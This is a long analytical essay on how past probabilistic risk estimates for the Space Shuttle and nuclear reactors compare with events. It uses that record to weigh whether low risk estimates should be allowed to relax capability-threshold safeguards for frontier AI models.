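# The track record of probabilistic risk estimates, and whether AI risk estimates should be allowed to loosen capability-threshold requirements

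## The question, and how a risk estimate can be checked against events

A risk estimate is a stated probability of a defined harm, such as a rocket exploding on launch or a reactor damaging its fuel within a year. Nuclear regulators have used such estimates since the 1970s to judge which protections a plant needs, and regulators in aviation, spaceflight and banking use them as well. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have started to make them too. Their safety rules, however, mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are described levels of AI ability that trigger set safeguards when a model reaches them. A threshold and a risk estimate can support opposite conclusions about the same model, and someone then has to decide which one to follow.

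### When a threshold and an estimate disagree

In a hypothetical case, a developer has promised strict safeguards for any model that could substantially help a person with basic training in biology to make a known biological weapon. The safeguards are burdensome. They consist of filters that will also turn away honest researchers, and heavy protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Testers find that the new model can give such help. This finding, the threshold verdict, triggers the safeguards under the developer's rules.

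Analysts at the same company then estimate how likely a disaster would be without them. They expect two attempts a year to use the model for this purpose. They give each attempt a 1 in 10 chance of getting past the model's ordinary refusals, then a 1 in 100 chance of producing a working agent, then a 1 in 100 chance of a release that kills more than a thousand people. The estimated risk is therefore 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000 per year. The developer's risk tolerance, meaning the highest probability of a defined harm that its rules allow, is 1 in 10,000 per year. Because the estimate is one-fifth of that, the developer asks to release the model with lighter safeguards. This is an estimate-based relaxation, which means loosening or delaying a fixed requirement because the estimated risk is low enough.

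The developer has a point, because harm depends on more than what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that it also depends on how many malicious people there are, how capable they are and how well society has prepared. They add that a threshold set without regard to likelihood can be stricter than the danger warrants. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) likewise treat capability scores as inputs to a risk calculation rather than as its result.

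If each of the three probabilities is really twice what the analysts estimated, the risk is eight times as high, at 1 in 6,250, and exceeds the tolerance. Nobody has good enough data on biological attacks to rule out errors of that size. The analysts' employer would also prefer a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies can exploit the looseness of risk estimation to get the results they desire, "with an added veneer of plausibility".

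One proposed remedy is a one-way rule, under which a risk estimate may add requirements but never remove them. The safeguards would then stay in place despite the estimate of 1 in 50,000. If the model had instead fallen below the threshold but the analysts had estimated the risk at 1 in 1,000, the developer would have to add safeguards.

The case for the rule is largely historical. Experts in spaceflight, nuclear power and banking gave numerical estimates of the chance of disaster that proved far too low. At NASA, managers put the chance of losing a shuttle near 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. AI developers understand their systems less well than those experts understood theirs, and they profit from a low estimate. On this argument, a low estimate therefore deserves no weight against a safeguard, whereas a developer has little motive to invent a high one.

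Koessler and colleagues do not go that far. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, let risk estimates inform decisions without determining them, and give the estimates more weight as they improve. They also want estimates to help set the capability thresholds. That complicates the one-way rule, because anyone who decides how much biological skill is too much has already made some guess about risk, even if they don't state it. The rule therefore governs only what a developer may do with a new estimate once the threshold is in place.

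Nuclear regulators have faced the same conflict for decades, between what they call deterministic and probabilistic analysis. Deterministic analysis tests whether a plant survives a set of prescribed accidents, however improbable, while probabilistic analysis estimates how often accidents of all kinds will happen. WENRA (2007), the association of Western European nuclear regulators, holds that safety should rest essentially on deterministic design, with probabilistic analysis as a complement. The Canadian regulator, the CNSC, publishes the criteria its staff apply when a licensee presents both kinds of argument together. Touzet and colleagues found that all five sectors they studied, from submarines to finance, combine the two approaches. One deterministic requirement, for example, is that an airliner must be able to climb away after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however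 rarely engines fail then. The one-way rule concerns only which approach should yield when the two conflict.

### How a probabilistic risk assessment reaches its number

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method of listing accident sequences, estimating the probability of each and adding the probabilities to get a total risk. According to the *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), analysts first specify the outcome they want to prevent. Next they list the initiating events that could lead to it, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each occurs. They then use two kinds of diagram. An event tree runs forward from the initiating event and branches wherever a safety system may work or fail. A fault tree runs backward from the failure of one system to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could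 cause it.

In a made-up example, a reactor loses grid power once every twenty years on average, a frequency of 0.05 per year. The event tree then branches on whether the emergency generators start and, if they do, whether the cooling pumps run. The fuel is damaged in two branches, one where the generators fail to start and one where they start but the pumps fail to run.

On one branch the generators fail. The fault tree shows that the plant loses all power only if both of its two generators fail. Each fails to start one time in fifty, so if the failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The branch has a frequency of 0.05 × 0.0004, or 2 in 100,000 per year. On the other branch the generators start but the pumps fail, which a separate fault tree puts at 0.0002. That branch has a frequency of 0.05 × 0.9996 × 0.0002, or about 1 in 100,000 per year. The sum, 3 in 100,000,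 is the reactor's core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents that damage a reactor's fuel, per reactor per year. A real PRA repeats this calculation for every initiating event and may add up thousands of sequences.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the generators fail independently. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two valves on redundant lines, similar in design and manufacture and working in the same environment. The chance that both fail is higher than the product of their separate failure rates. Suppose that one generator failure in twenty comes from a cause that stops both machines, such as contaminated fuel. Each generator still fails one time in fifty, but the chance of losing both rises from 0.0004 to about 0.0014, and the core damage frequency rises from 3 to nearly 8 in 100,000.

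A worse mistake is an omission error, in which the assessment leaves out a real accident sequence or badly underrates it. Suppose the analysts overlook an earthquake that comes once in 10,000 years and would wreck the grid connection, the generators and the pumps together. The true frequency is then 13 in 100,000, more than four times the estimate, and checking the multiplication will not reveal the error. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide for the NRC, that analysts typically do not quantify this kind of uncertainty.

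Omitting accident sequences from a PRA can only lower its total, since no sequence has a negative probability. This is a good reason to suspect that PRAs underestimate risk, but it isn't proof, because other errors raise the total. Analysts often start with deliberately pessimistic assumptions and refine only the sequences that look important. Siu and colleagues also report that early nuclear PRAs used expert judgement to estimate the frequencies of initiating events, and that these estimates were higher than later statistics supported. Whether the errors make a PRA's total too low or too high has to be determined case by case.

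A careful PRA also yields a range of values, and this matters when someone compares it with a tolerance. Siu and colleagues work through a plant whose core damage frequency probably lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 per year. The median of their distribution is 1 in 100,000. The mean, which the long upper tail pulls upward, is about 1 in 37,000. A tolerance of 1 in 50,000 would pass this plant on its median and fail it on its mean, with no disagreement at all about the engineering. (NRC guidance uses the mean.)

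Researchers have begun to apply these tools to AI. Touzet and colleagues sketch an event tree that starts when a company releases, without adequate safeguards, a model that can write highly convincing phishing messages. It branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the new attack and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. These tools need a list of the ways a system can fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound those failures, but nobody can yet do this for a general-purpose model in an open-ended setting. Most current AI risk models also assume that the steps of an attack are independent. But a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it, so the steps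 tend to become easier together, much as contaminated fuel stops both generators.

### Numbers that come from elsewhere

Several of the best-known failed risk estimates did not come from a PRA. The source of an estimate matters because one method's failure is only weak evidence about another method's reliability.

Some risk estimates are management assertions, which express an organisation's confidence without a calculation that could support them. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the loss of Challenger, Feynman asked what lay behind management's "fantastic faith in the machinery". Such an estimate can be wrong by any factor. When events contradict it, the failure discredits the managers who asserted it, and perhaps the institution that let them, but it is weak evidence about what a competent probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) would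 have found.

A past frequency is the number of accidents divided by the years or flights in which they could have happened. It has the advantage of resting on real events, but it assumes that every plant in the count is as dangerous as every other, and as dangerous now as it was decades ago. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. Siu and colleagues reject it for reactors, which differ in design and site and which their owners have modified, often because of the accidents in the count. The assumption looks even worse for AI, since the next model may be able to do things that no model in the record could.

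Banks have relied on statistical models that fit a mathematical distribution to past data and use it to estimate the chance of outcomes more extreme than most or all of those in the data. These estimates can be badly wrong if the process changes or if events influence one another. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a naive model that treats phishing attacks as independent draws. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the model will understate the chance that an attack eventually gets through.

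That leaves expert judgement. At its best, it follows a protocol in which organisers train the experts to state calibrated probabilities, collect answers from a varied panel and record how uncertain each person is. Touzet and colleagues describe one technique for AI, in which cybersecurity specialists see a task that a model can solve and estimate how likely an attacker with such a model would be to complete a given step of an attack.

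A single estimate can mix these kinds. The biological estimate in the invented case was structured like a PRA, as a chain of events with a probability at each link, but every number in it was a judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that risk management standards accept descriptions in words or bands as well as precise figures, and a developer may argue from "very low" instead of 1 in 50,000. "Very low" can be checked against events only after its author has specified what range of probabilities it covers.

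### Testing an estimate against few events

Disasters are rare, which makes estimates of their probability hard to check, but not always impossible. If each flight of a spacecraft fails with probability *p*, and flights are independent, the chance of at least one loss in *n* flights is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to three values of *p*.

| Chance of loss per flight | At least one loss in 25 flights | No loss in 25 flights | No loss in 100 flights |
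|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.025% | 99.975% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 78% | 37% |
| 1 in 25 | 64% | 36% | 1.7% |

If a spacecraft is lost within its first 25 flights, that single loss refutes, for practical purposes, a risk estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that risk, the chance of a loss within 25 flights is only 1 in 4,000. At a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, such a loss is unremarkable and nearly 900 times as probable. Evidence that strong overwhelms most prior opinions. Someone who began 99% sure of the 1 in 100,000 figure, and gave the remaining 1% to 1 in 100, should end up only about 10% sure of the lower figure.

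The same loss barely helps distinguish a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 25. At least one loss in 25 flights is about three times as probable if the risk is 1 in 25 as it is if the risk is 1 in 100, and exactly one loss is about twice as probable. Yet the difference between those risks could easily decide whether a crew should fly. A few events can reveal that an estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but they are almost no help in detecting an error of a factor of four.

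Clean records are weaker evidence of low risk than people tend to suppose. Twenty-five flights without a loss are almost certain if the risk of loss is 1 in 100,000 per flight, but they would also happen 78% of the time if the risk were 1 in 100. Showing from flight experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the risk is no higher than 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 flights without a loss. Likewise, a developer can't show that the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack is very low just by pointing to several years without one.

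Nuclear reactors show how uncertain a risk estimate remains when it is based on only a few events. Siu and colleagues use the American record of one core damage accident (at Three Mile Island in 1979) in about 3,840 reactor-years, and treat all the plants as alike. They estimate a core damage frequency of about 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a 90% range from 1 in 100,000 to 8 in 10,000, so the top of the range is more than fifty times the bottom.

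Siu and colleagues compare a PRA to the statement that seven is the most likely total for two fair dice, which a roll of twelve would not disprove. Investigators can learn more from a single accident by comparing its causes with those in the assessment than by only counting it. If the accident followed a sequence that the analysts had listed and rated as unlikely, they may simply have been unlucky. If the sequence appeared nowhere in their trees, that one accident is enough to show that they made an omission error.

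Analysts can also test the inputs to a risk estimate. Pumps and valves fail often enough to give good statistics, and the NRC found that the component failure rates in nuclear PRAs were generally consistent with operating experience. This is evidence that the inputs are sound, but it cannot show that the PRAs include every accident sequence.

AI estimates are harder to test in nearly every respect. The catastrophes have not happened, and Jackson and colleagues add that developers and others have not documented the near misses well. Researchers can test some links in a chain by giving half of a group of volunteers access to a model and measuring how much further they get with a difficult task than the others. No such experiment can measure how many people will attempt an attack next year, and in the invented case the whole estimate scales with that number.

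### What would support a one-way rule

A list of disasters that followed reassuring estimates is weaker support for the one-way rule than it looks. Imagine 1,000 installations, each with a correct estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident per year. On average, there will be one accident a year. After a decade, there will have been about ten accidents at installations whose operators had called the danger remote, although every estimate was right. Estimates that were too high are missing from such a list because they leave no accident to investigate. Supporting the rule therefore requires evidence that estimates erred low by more than bad luck can explain, and a fair search for that evidence has to include cases where the estimate held.

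The size of the error matters as well as its direction. In the invented case, the developer's estimate was one-fifth of the tolerance, so the decision would have been the same even if the true risk were three times the estimate. With an estimate of 1 in 10 million, the true risk could be nearly a thousand times higher without changing the decision. Estimators' usual optimism is therefore a reason to forbid relaxation only if it exceeds the gap between their estimate and the tolerance.

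One argument would justify the rule with almost no historical evidence. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods for estimating AI risk may work as lower bounds, because they cover only a fraction of the ways harm could come about. If so, the asymmetry follows, since a lower bound above the tolerance shows that the risk is too high, but one below it leaves open whether it is. A defender of relaxation would have to reply that the omitted risk is small or that analysts can allow for it. Past estimates are some of the best evidence available on how much risk estimates tend to omit.

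Past risk estimates are evidence about AI only to the extent that the cases are alike. At the AI Action Summit, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought AI companies together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries. Their paper, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, reports that some participants doubted that precise probabilistic limits would transfer to AI, because frontier systems keep changing, have many uses and have little incident data. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss thresholds. If AI is too unlike a reactor for nuclear methods to work on it, the failures of those methods are also weaker evidence about AI.

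Historical arguments most often skip the last requirement. The case for the one-way rule depends on comparing two policies, so the record has to show that relaxing requirements because of estimates did more harm than keeping the fixed requirements would have done. An estimate that nobody used to relax a requirement is evidence about accuracy but doesn't settle this comparison. Fixed rules also have drawbacks and can be mistaken. Before 1975, American reactor rules concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe as the accident a plant must withstand. Siu and colleagues recount that it took the first comprehensive nuclear PRA to show that a break in a small pipe could contribute more to the risk.

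## The Space Shuttle: estimates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 35

The Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights killed everyone aboard, a rate of about 1 in 68. Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, and Columbia broke up during re-entry in February 2003, on the 113th. Before Challenger, people in and around NASA had put the risk anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 35. The lesson of the case depends on which of these estimates were based on calculation.

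### Who estimated what before Challenger

NASA needed a figure largely because it planned to use the shuttle to launch Galileo, a Jupiter probe whose power supply contained plutonium that an accident could scatter. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, examined this danger as chairman of a safety panel by counting past rocket failures. Feynman reports that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. The count includes the first flights of new designs, whose faults engineers then fix, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature rocket. Special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, so even at a failure rate of 1 in 100 per booster, the boosters alone would destroy the shuttle on about one flight in 50.

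A study for NASA started from a similar launch history but reached a different estimate. According to Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the analysts identified the boosters as the greatest danger and found that such rockets had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA set that rate aside and, citing engineering judgement, assumed that a booster would fail only once in 1,000 to 10,000 launches. Jones does not name the study, but it is almost certainly an analysis by Wiggins, for which *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the same range.

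According to *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001), NASA required its early analysts to treat the opinions of its own experts as data. Those experts put the chance of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight, an estimate not based on any analysis of the booster. Studies that relied on such opinions found that NASA would lose one shuttle in several thousand flights.

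Air Force reviewers objected to the "arbitrary assignment of risk levels apparently per sponsor direction" and used the boosters' record to estimate a failure rate of around 1 in 100. The highest risk estimate of the period, 1 in 35 for the loss of a shuttle and its crew, comes from an analysis by Weatherwax that Benjamin and colleagues list without saying who commissioned it. It was probably part of the Air Force review, because it is consistent with the Air Force's booster figure. Two boosters that each fail once in 100 flights contribute a risk of 1 in 50, and all other causes need add only about 1 in 117 to make 1 in 35. NASA did not adopt the Air Force's figure. Its Johnson Space Center did its own safety analysis and put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

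Engineers disagreed widely about the risk of main engine failure, so the familiar contrast between managers at 1 in 100,000 and engineers at 1 in 100 is a little too neat. When Feynman collected estimates, engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center said 1 in 300, the managers above them said 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman also made his own rough calculation. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in total and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. A mission uses each engine for about 500 seconds, so this meant at least one surprise in 500 engine-missions. He took 1 in 500 as the minimum contribution of unknown problems to a mission's risk, before adding the known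 problems that engineers had not solved. This was a crude allowance for omission errors, and the appendix mentions no such allowance in the other engine estimates.

All the evidence in the appendix suggests that management's 1 in 100,000 did not come from a PRA. The Johnson Space Center supplied shuttle data for the plutonium safety analysis in a February 1985 document. It argued there that failure rates from uncrewed rockets did not apply, because the probability of success on a crewed vehicle "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The center also described the difference between uncrewed and crewed programmes as "numerical probability usage versus engineering judgment", and said the shuttle relied on judgement. It defended that choice by citing NASA's historically high rate of success, the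 same kind of record that Ullian had counted. NASA had therefore declined in writing to use PRA, the method that the loss of Challenger is said to discredit.

### Did Apollo turn NASA against probabilities?

A popular explanation for that refusal goes back to the Moon programme. According to Jones, a NASA analysis put Apollo's chance of success at "less than 5 percent", the agency's head feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm", and NASA stopped assessing risk. Boyer (2018), of the Johnson Space Center, gives a shorter version, in which NASA believed the estimated risk was too high and dropped the method until after Challenger. But NASA's own handbook, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for NASA Managers and Practitioners* (Stamatelatos, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2002), introduces the story with "Legend has it".

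Documents from the time support the legend's claim that the estimates were discouraging more strongly than its claim that the work suddenly stopped. NASA's *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) gives a 73% chance of a successful lunar landing mission and a 96% chance that the crew would survive, against goals of 90% and 99.9%. These figures combined the reliability that NASA's centers and contractors had allotted to each stage of the vehicle, so they were closer to allocations than to predictions. Still, a 4% chance of losing the crew was forty times what the goal allowed, and the officials who reported it said that proper predictions would follow in the next quarter. Two years later, White and Hock (1967) published *Reliability Prediction Activities in the Apollo Program*. If someone at the top did forbid such work, the order came later than in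 the legend or did not reach everyone.

The legendary estimate was also badly wrong, at least for the spacecraft that eventually flew. Apollo crews set out to land on the Moon seven times and succeeded six times. If each mission had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least six successes would be about 1 in 10 million. At 73%, it would be about 40%. Paté-Cornell and Dillon say the estimate was pessimistic because analysts entered a deliberately cautious failure rate for each subsystem, and the caution compounded. For example, a spacecraft that needs all 100 of its subsystems, each 99.9% reliable, succeeds 90% of the time. An analyst who cautiously enters 99% for each will report a success rate of 37%.

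A fair list of failed risk estimates should therefore include Apollo's, which overestimated the risk. It probably did turn some people at NASA against the method, but there were other causes. Bell and Esch (1989) point to politics and a traditional engineering culture in *The Space Shuttle*, an article on NASA's approach to risk. Paté-Cornell and Dillon add that NASA's engineers were used to safety factors, and that many thought probabilities based partly on judgement were too subjective to guide decisions.

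### How the rules loosened without a calculation

NASA managed shuttle risk with a list of critical items instead of probabilities. Engineers recorded how each component could fail and the worst result. They classed a component as Criticality 1 if its failure alone could destroy the shuttle or kill its crew. NASA's policy forbade flying with critical items aboard, so each needed a waiver, supported by a written reason for keeping it. NASA could therefore relax a fixed requirement through a standing procedure, without estimating a probability. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) found that NASA used the written reasons to justify accepting existing designs and made little effort to design the failures out. The list grew from 2,369 items to 4,686 when NASA and its contractors reviewed it after the accident, but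 it gave managers no way to tell which items were most likely to kill a crew.

The O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the boosters, were not supposed to erode at all, but hot gas reached them on several flights. On flight 51-C, the gas eroded a ring a third of the way through its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to the depth of a full radius, so NASA officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". Feynman disagreed, comparing the ring to a bridge designed to carry a load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not expect any crack and cannot say how far the next one will go.

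Officials had a mathematical model of the erosion, but it was fitted to data without an understanding of the process. Measured erosion ranged from half to twice the predicted depth, so an erosion of twice the prediction was quite possible from that scatter alone. The strength of the gas jet added further uncertainty because it depended on unpredictable holes in the joint's putty. The safe return of earlier flights became the main argument for the next one. An O-ring in the right-hand booster failed on Challenger's last flight.

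NASA similarly relaxed its limits on turbine blades in the main engines. Under a rule it had adopted from aviation, a part could run for a given time only if two samples had each run twice as long without failing. The Federal Aviation Administration counts a crack in a blade as a failure. Blades in the high-pressure fuel pump then began to crack, the earliest after 1,375 seconds of running, adjusted to full power. The old margin would have set the limit at half that, less than 690 seconds, but NASA set it at 1,375.

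Officials defended this 1,900-second limit as cautious because it was half the 3,800 seconds that one turbine had run without a crack. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. The earliest crack was found at 1,375 seconds, but it could have formed at any time after the previous clean inspection at 1,100. Officials also argued that only a complete fracture should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that they may have been right that cracks grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them. The relaxed blade limit did not cause the Challenger accident, since all three main engines worked properly on that flight.

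A one-way rule would not have stopped either relaxation, because neither relied on a risk estimate. An estimate might even have helped. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later analysis by Kaplan, who showed that NASA could have inferred a much higher probability of failure than it assumed from the near misses before Challenger. To keep the margins in place, a rule would have had to cover verbal arguments as well as numerical ones.

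### The assessments after Challenger

NASA returned to PRA slowly, and plutonium again prompted it to do so. Before it could launch Galileo, which carried plutonium, NASA had to pay for an independent assessment, which covered only the ascent and gave a median risk of 1 in 78. The first attempt at a comprehensive PRA of a whole mission, in 1995, put the risk between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230. A limited-scope assessment in 1998 gave 1 in 234, and a later full-scope one gave results from 1 in 161 to 1 in 90.

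Benjamin and colleagues also show a limited PRA with a result of 1 in 131, which their chart dates to 1985, almost certainly a misprint for 1995. The result is close to 1 in 132, the geometric mean of 1 in 76 and 1 in 230, and the middle of such a range usually lies near its geometric mean. *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, by Williams, Ross and Nieberding, likewise places the optimistic PRAs after Challenger and about a dozen years after the first launch. If the 1985 date were correct, NASA would already have had a respectable estimate when it launched Challenger.

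Near the end of the programme, *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, reported a mean risk of 1 in 85, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. The version NASA presented in 2006 had given 1 in 67. The table compares the main estimates with what happened, assuming for simplicity that the risk was the same on every flight.

| Estimated risk per flight | Origin | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
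|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | Wiggins, low end | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Wiggins, high end | 0.8% |
| 1 in 234 | PRA of 1998 | 11% |
| 1 in 131 | PRA of 1995 | 28% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers | 39% |
| 1 in 85 | PRA of 2009 | 47% |
| 1 in 35 | Weatherwax | 90% |

The two losses rule out management's figure and make even the high end of the Wiggins range hard to believe. They are compatible with every PRA in the table and with Weatherwax's 1 in 35, which gives a 26% chance of losing two shuttles or fewer. Hamlin and colleagues stress how well their 1 in 85 agrees with the flight record, but this is a weak test because they built the model after both accidents and could include the causes of both.

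The shuttle's risk changed over the life of the program. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied the PRA model from late in the program, which drew on three decades of knowledge, to the shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and then it changed in steps. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. A later ban on using Freon to apply the external tank's foam insulation led to more debris strikes and raised the risk by about 80%, and the changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

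Accounts of this study disagree about the first flight. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) summarises a February 2011 newspaper report that gave the risk as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next sixteen and 1 in 90 at the end. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce the results NASA published later that year, which start at 1 in 12 and then go to 1 in 10. NASA's published figure is the better one for the first flight. The difference doesn't affect the argument, because both accounts put the risk near 1 in 10 by the time of Challenger.

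Estimates made in hindsight can also be wrong. If the risk really was 1 in 10 per flight, NASA had only an 8% chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss. NASA may have been lucky, or analysts who knew exactly how two shuttles had been lost may have given those two causes somewhat too much weight. A true early risk of 1 in 20 or 1 in 30 would fit the flight record better, and would mean the early estimates were two or three times closer to the true risk than they now appear.

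### Was the method at fault, or the people who ignored it?

Critics of PRA can point out that NASA's estimates were still too low in the 1990s, when it had analysts, money and a decade of flights to draw on. The 1995 figure of 1 in 131 was about half the loss rate over the whole programme. The hindsight study suggests a larger error. A 40% cut from 1 in 10 leaves a risk of about 1 in 17 after the Challenger redesign, nearly eight times the PRA's figure, though later improvements had narrowed that gap by 1995. Williams and colleagues blame the neglect of human causes. They traced most of more than fifty failures and other serious incidents to mistakes in design, testing and checking, whereas a PRA typically models the failure of parts. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, add that PRAs usually describe a mature vehicle,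 whereas new ones fail far more often on their early flights.

Some of the missing risk came from micrometeoroids, which the 1995 analysts counted only as a threat to the heat-shield tiles. In the 2009 PRA, micrometeoroids and orbital debris were the largest single danger, at 1 in 277. Adding all of that to the 1995 estimate of 1 in 131 gives about 1 in 89, although the 1995 estimate already included hits on the tiles. In the early 1990s, analysts studying the tiles had recognised that foam insulation could break off the external tank and strike the orbiter, and they ranked the tiles by danger so that NASA could inspect the worst ones first. Columbia was lost to such a strike, but the foam hit the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing, which their study did not cover.

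The case against NASA's managers depends on what they could have known in 1985. John Shannon, who later ran the shuttle programme, said of the hindsight study that "there was no way to know at the time". That is a fair defence of not knowing the risk was 1 in 10, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 1 in 100,000. Ullian's count, the Air Force review and the 1 in 35 estimate all pointed to a risk of a few percent. Benjamin and colleagues, who compare known and unrecognised risks across several industries, calculate that the true risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed PRA would then have shown. If the true risk was 1 in 10, such a PRA would have given about 1 in 50, which is too low but about 2,000 times closer to the truth than management's estimate.

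Both complaints are justified, but the errors differ greatly in size. PRA understated the shuttle's risk by a factor of two to ten, while estimates that overrode the evidence were off by a factor of 100 to 10,000. An organisation relying on the best available analysis would have needed a sizeable margin, but no margin it could have chosen would have made up for relying on its managers' confidence instead.

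NASA would not necessarily have saved Challenger by believing the most pessimistic estimate available. During Apollo, the most pessimistic estimate was badly wrong, and NASA kept flying the shuttle even after it had realistic estimates. Around the time of the Columbia accident, NASA put the risk at 1 in 145 per mission. Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary* calculated that this implies a 55% chance of losing at least one shuttle in 113 missions. An estimate can improve safety only if it changes what someone does. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in 1996 NASA's Administrator was unhappy to have spent billions of dollars on shuttle upgrades without knowing how much they improved safety, and ordered a PRA tool to guide the spending.

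The Galileo launch was the closest the shuttle programme came to letting a risk estimate decide whether a dangerous activity could go ahead. The independent analysts put the risk of an accident at 1 in 78 but concluded that the danger to the public was low, because an accident was unlikely to expose many people to plutonium. NASA launched the probe in October 1989 without incident, though one safe launch is almost no evidence about a risk that small. The analysts accepted a high accident risk for the shuttle and argued separately about the harm, a difference from the 1985 reasoning that outsiders could check.

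## Nuclear power: predicted core damage and the Fukushima accident

While NASA was running the shuttle without probabilistic risk estimates, American nuclear regulators took methods that NASA and the Department of Defense had developed and applied them to reactors. Reactors provide a better test of PRA than the shuttle does, because analysts calculated core damage frequencies for many of them in advance and there is a long operating record to compare with those predictions. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial plants had accumulated more than 15,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year).

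### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Early official estimates of the probability of a reactor disaster were little more than guesses. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission relied in 1957 on a poll of experts, who put the probability of the worst accident at around 1 in a million per reactor-year. The commission admitted that nobody knew the exact probability or ever would.

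The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) calculated the risk of accidents instead of guessing it. Sixty people worked on it over three years under Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT. They estimated the chance of a core melt, a less extreme event than the disaster in the 1957 poll, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. That meant an average of one melt every 200 years across the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980. They thought their accident probabilities might be five times too high or too low, which would put the annual chance of a core melt between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor. They conceded that nobody could prove their list of accidents complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one.

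They also found it "significant" that some 200 reactor-years had passed without a meltdown. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, the physicist Raju (2014) objects that this record was too short to support an estimate of 1 in 20,000.

Critics attacked the study, and in 1977 the NRC appointed outside reviewers. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found errors in both directions, so they could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. The analysts had treated common-cause failures poorly, which may have lowered the estimate. But they had also used cautious regulatory assumptions throughout and given operators no credit for improvising, as operators did during the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant. The reviewers were certain that the stated uncertainty was too narrow, but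 could not say by how much. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the risk.

Lewis and his colleagues nevertheless called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that analysts could use it to show, with high confidence, that core melts were much less frequent than the upper limit set by experience. On the industry's side, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the mean estimate was probably 12 times too high. It agreed that the error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13.

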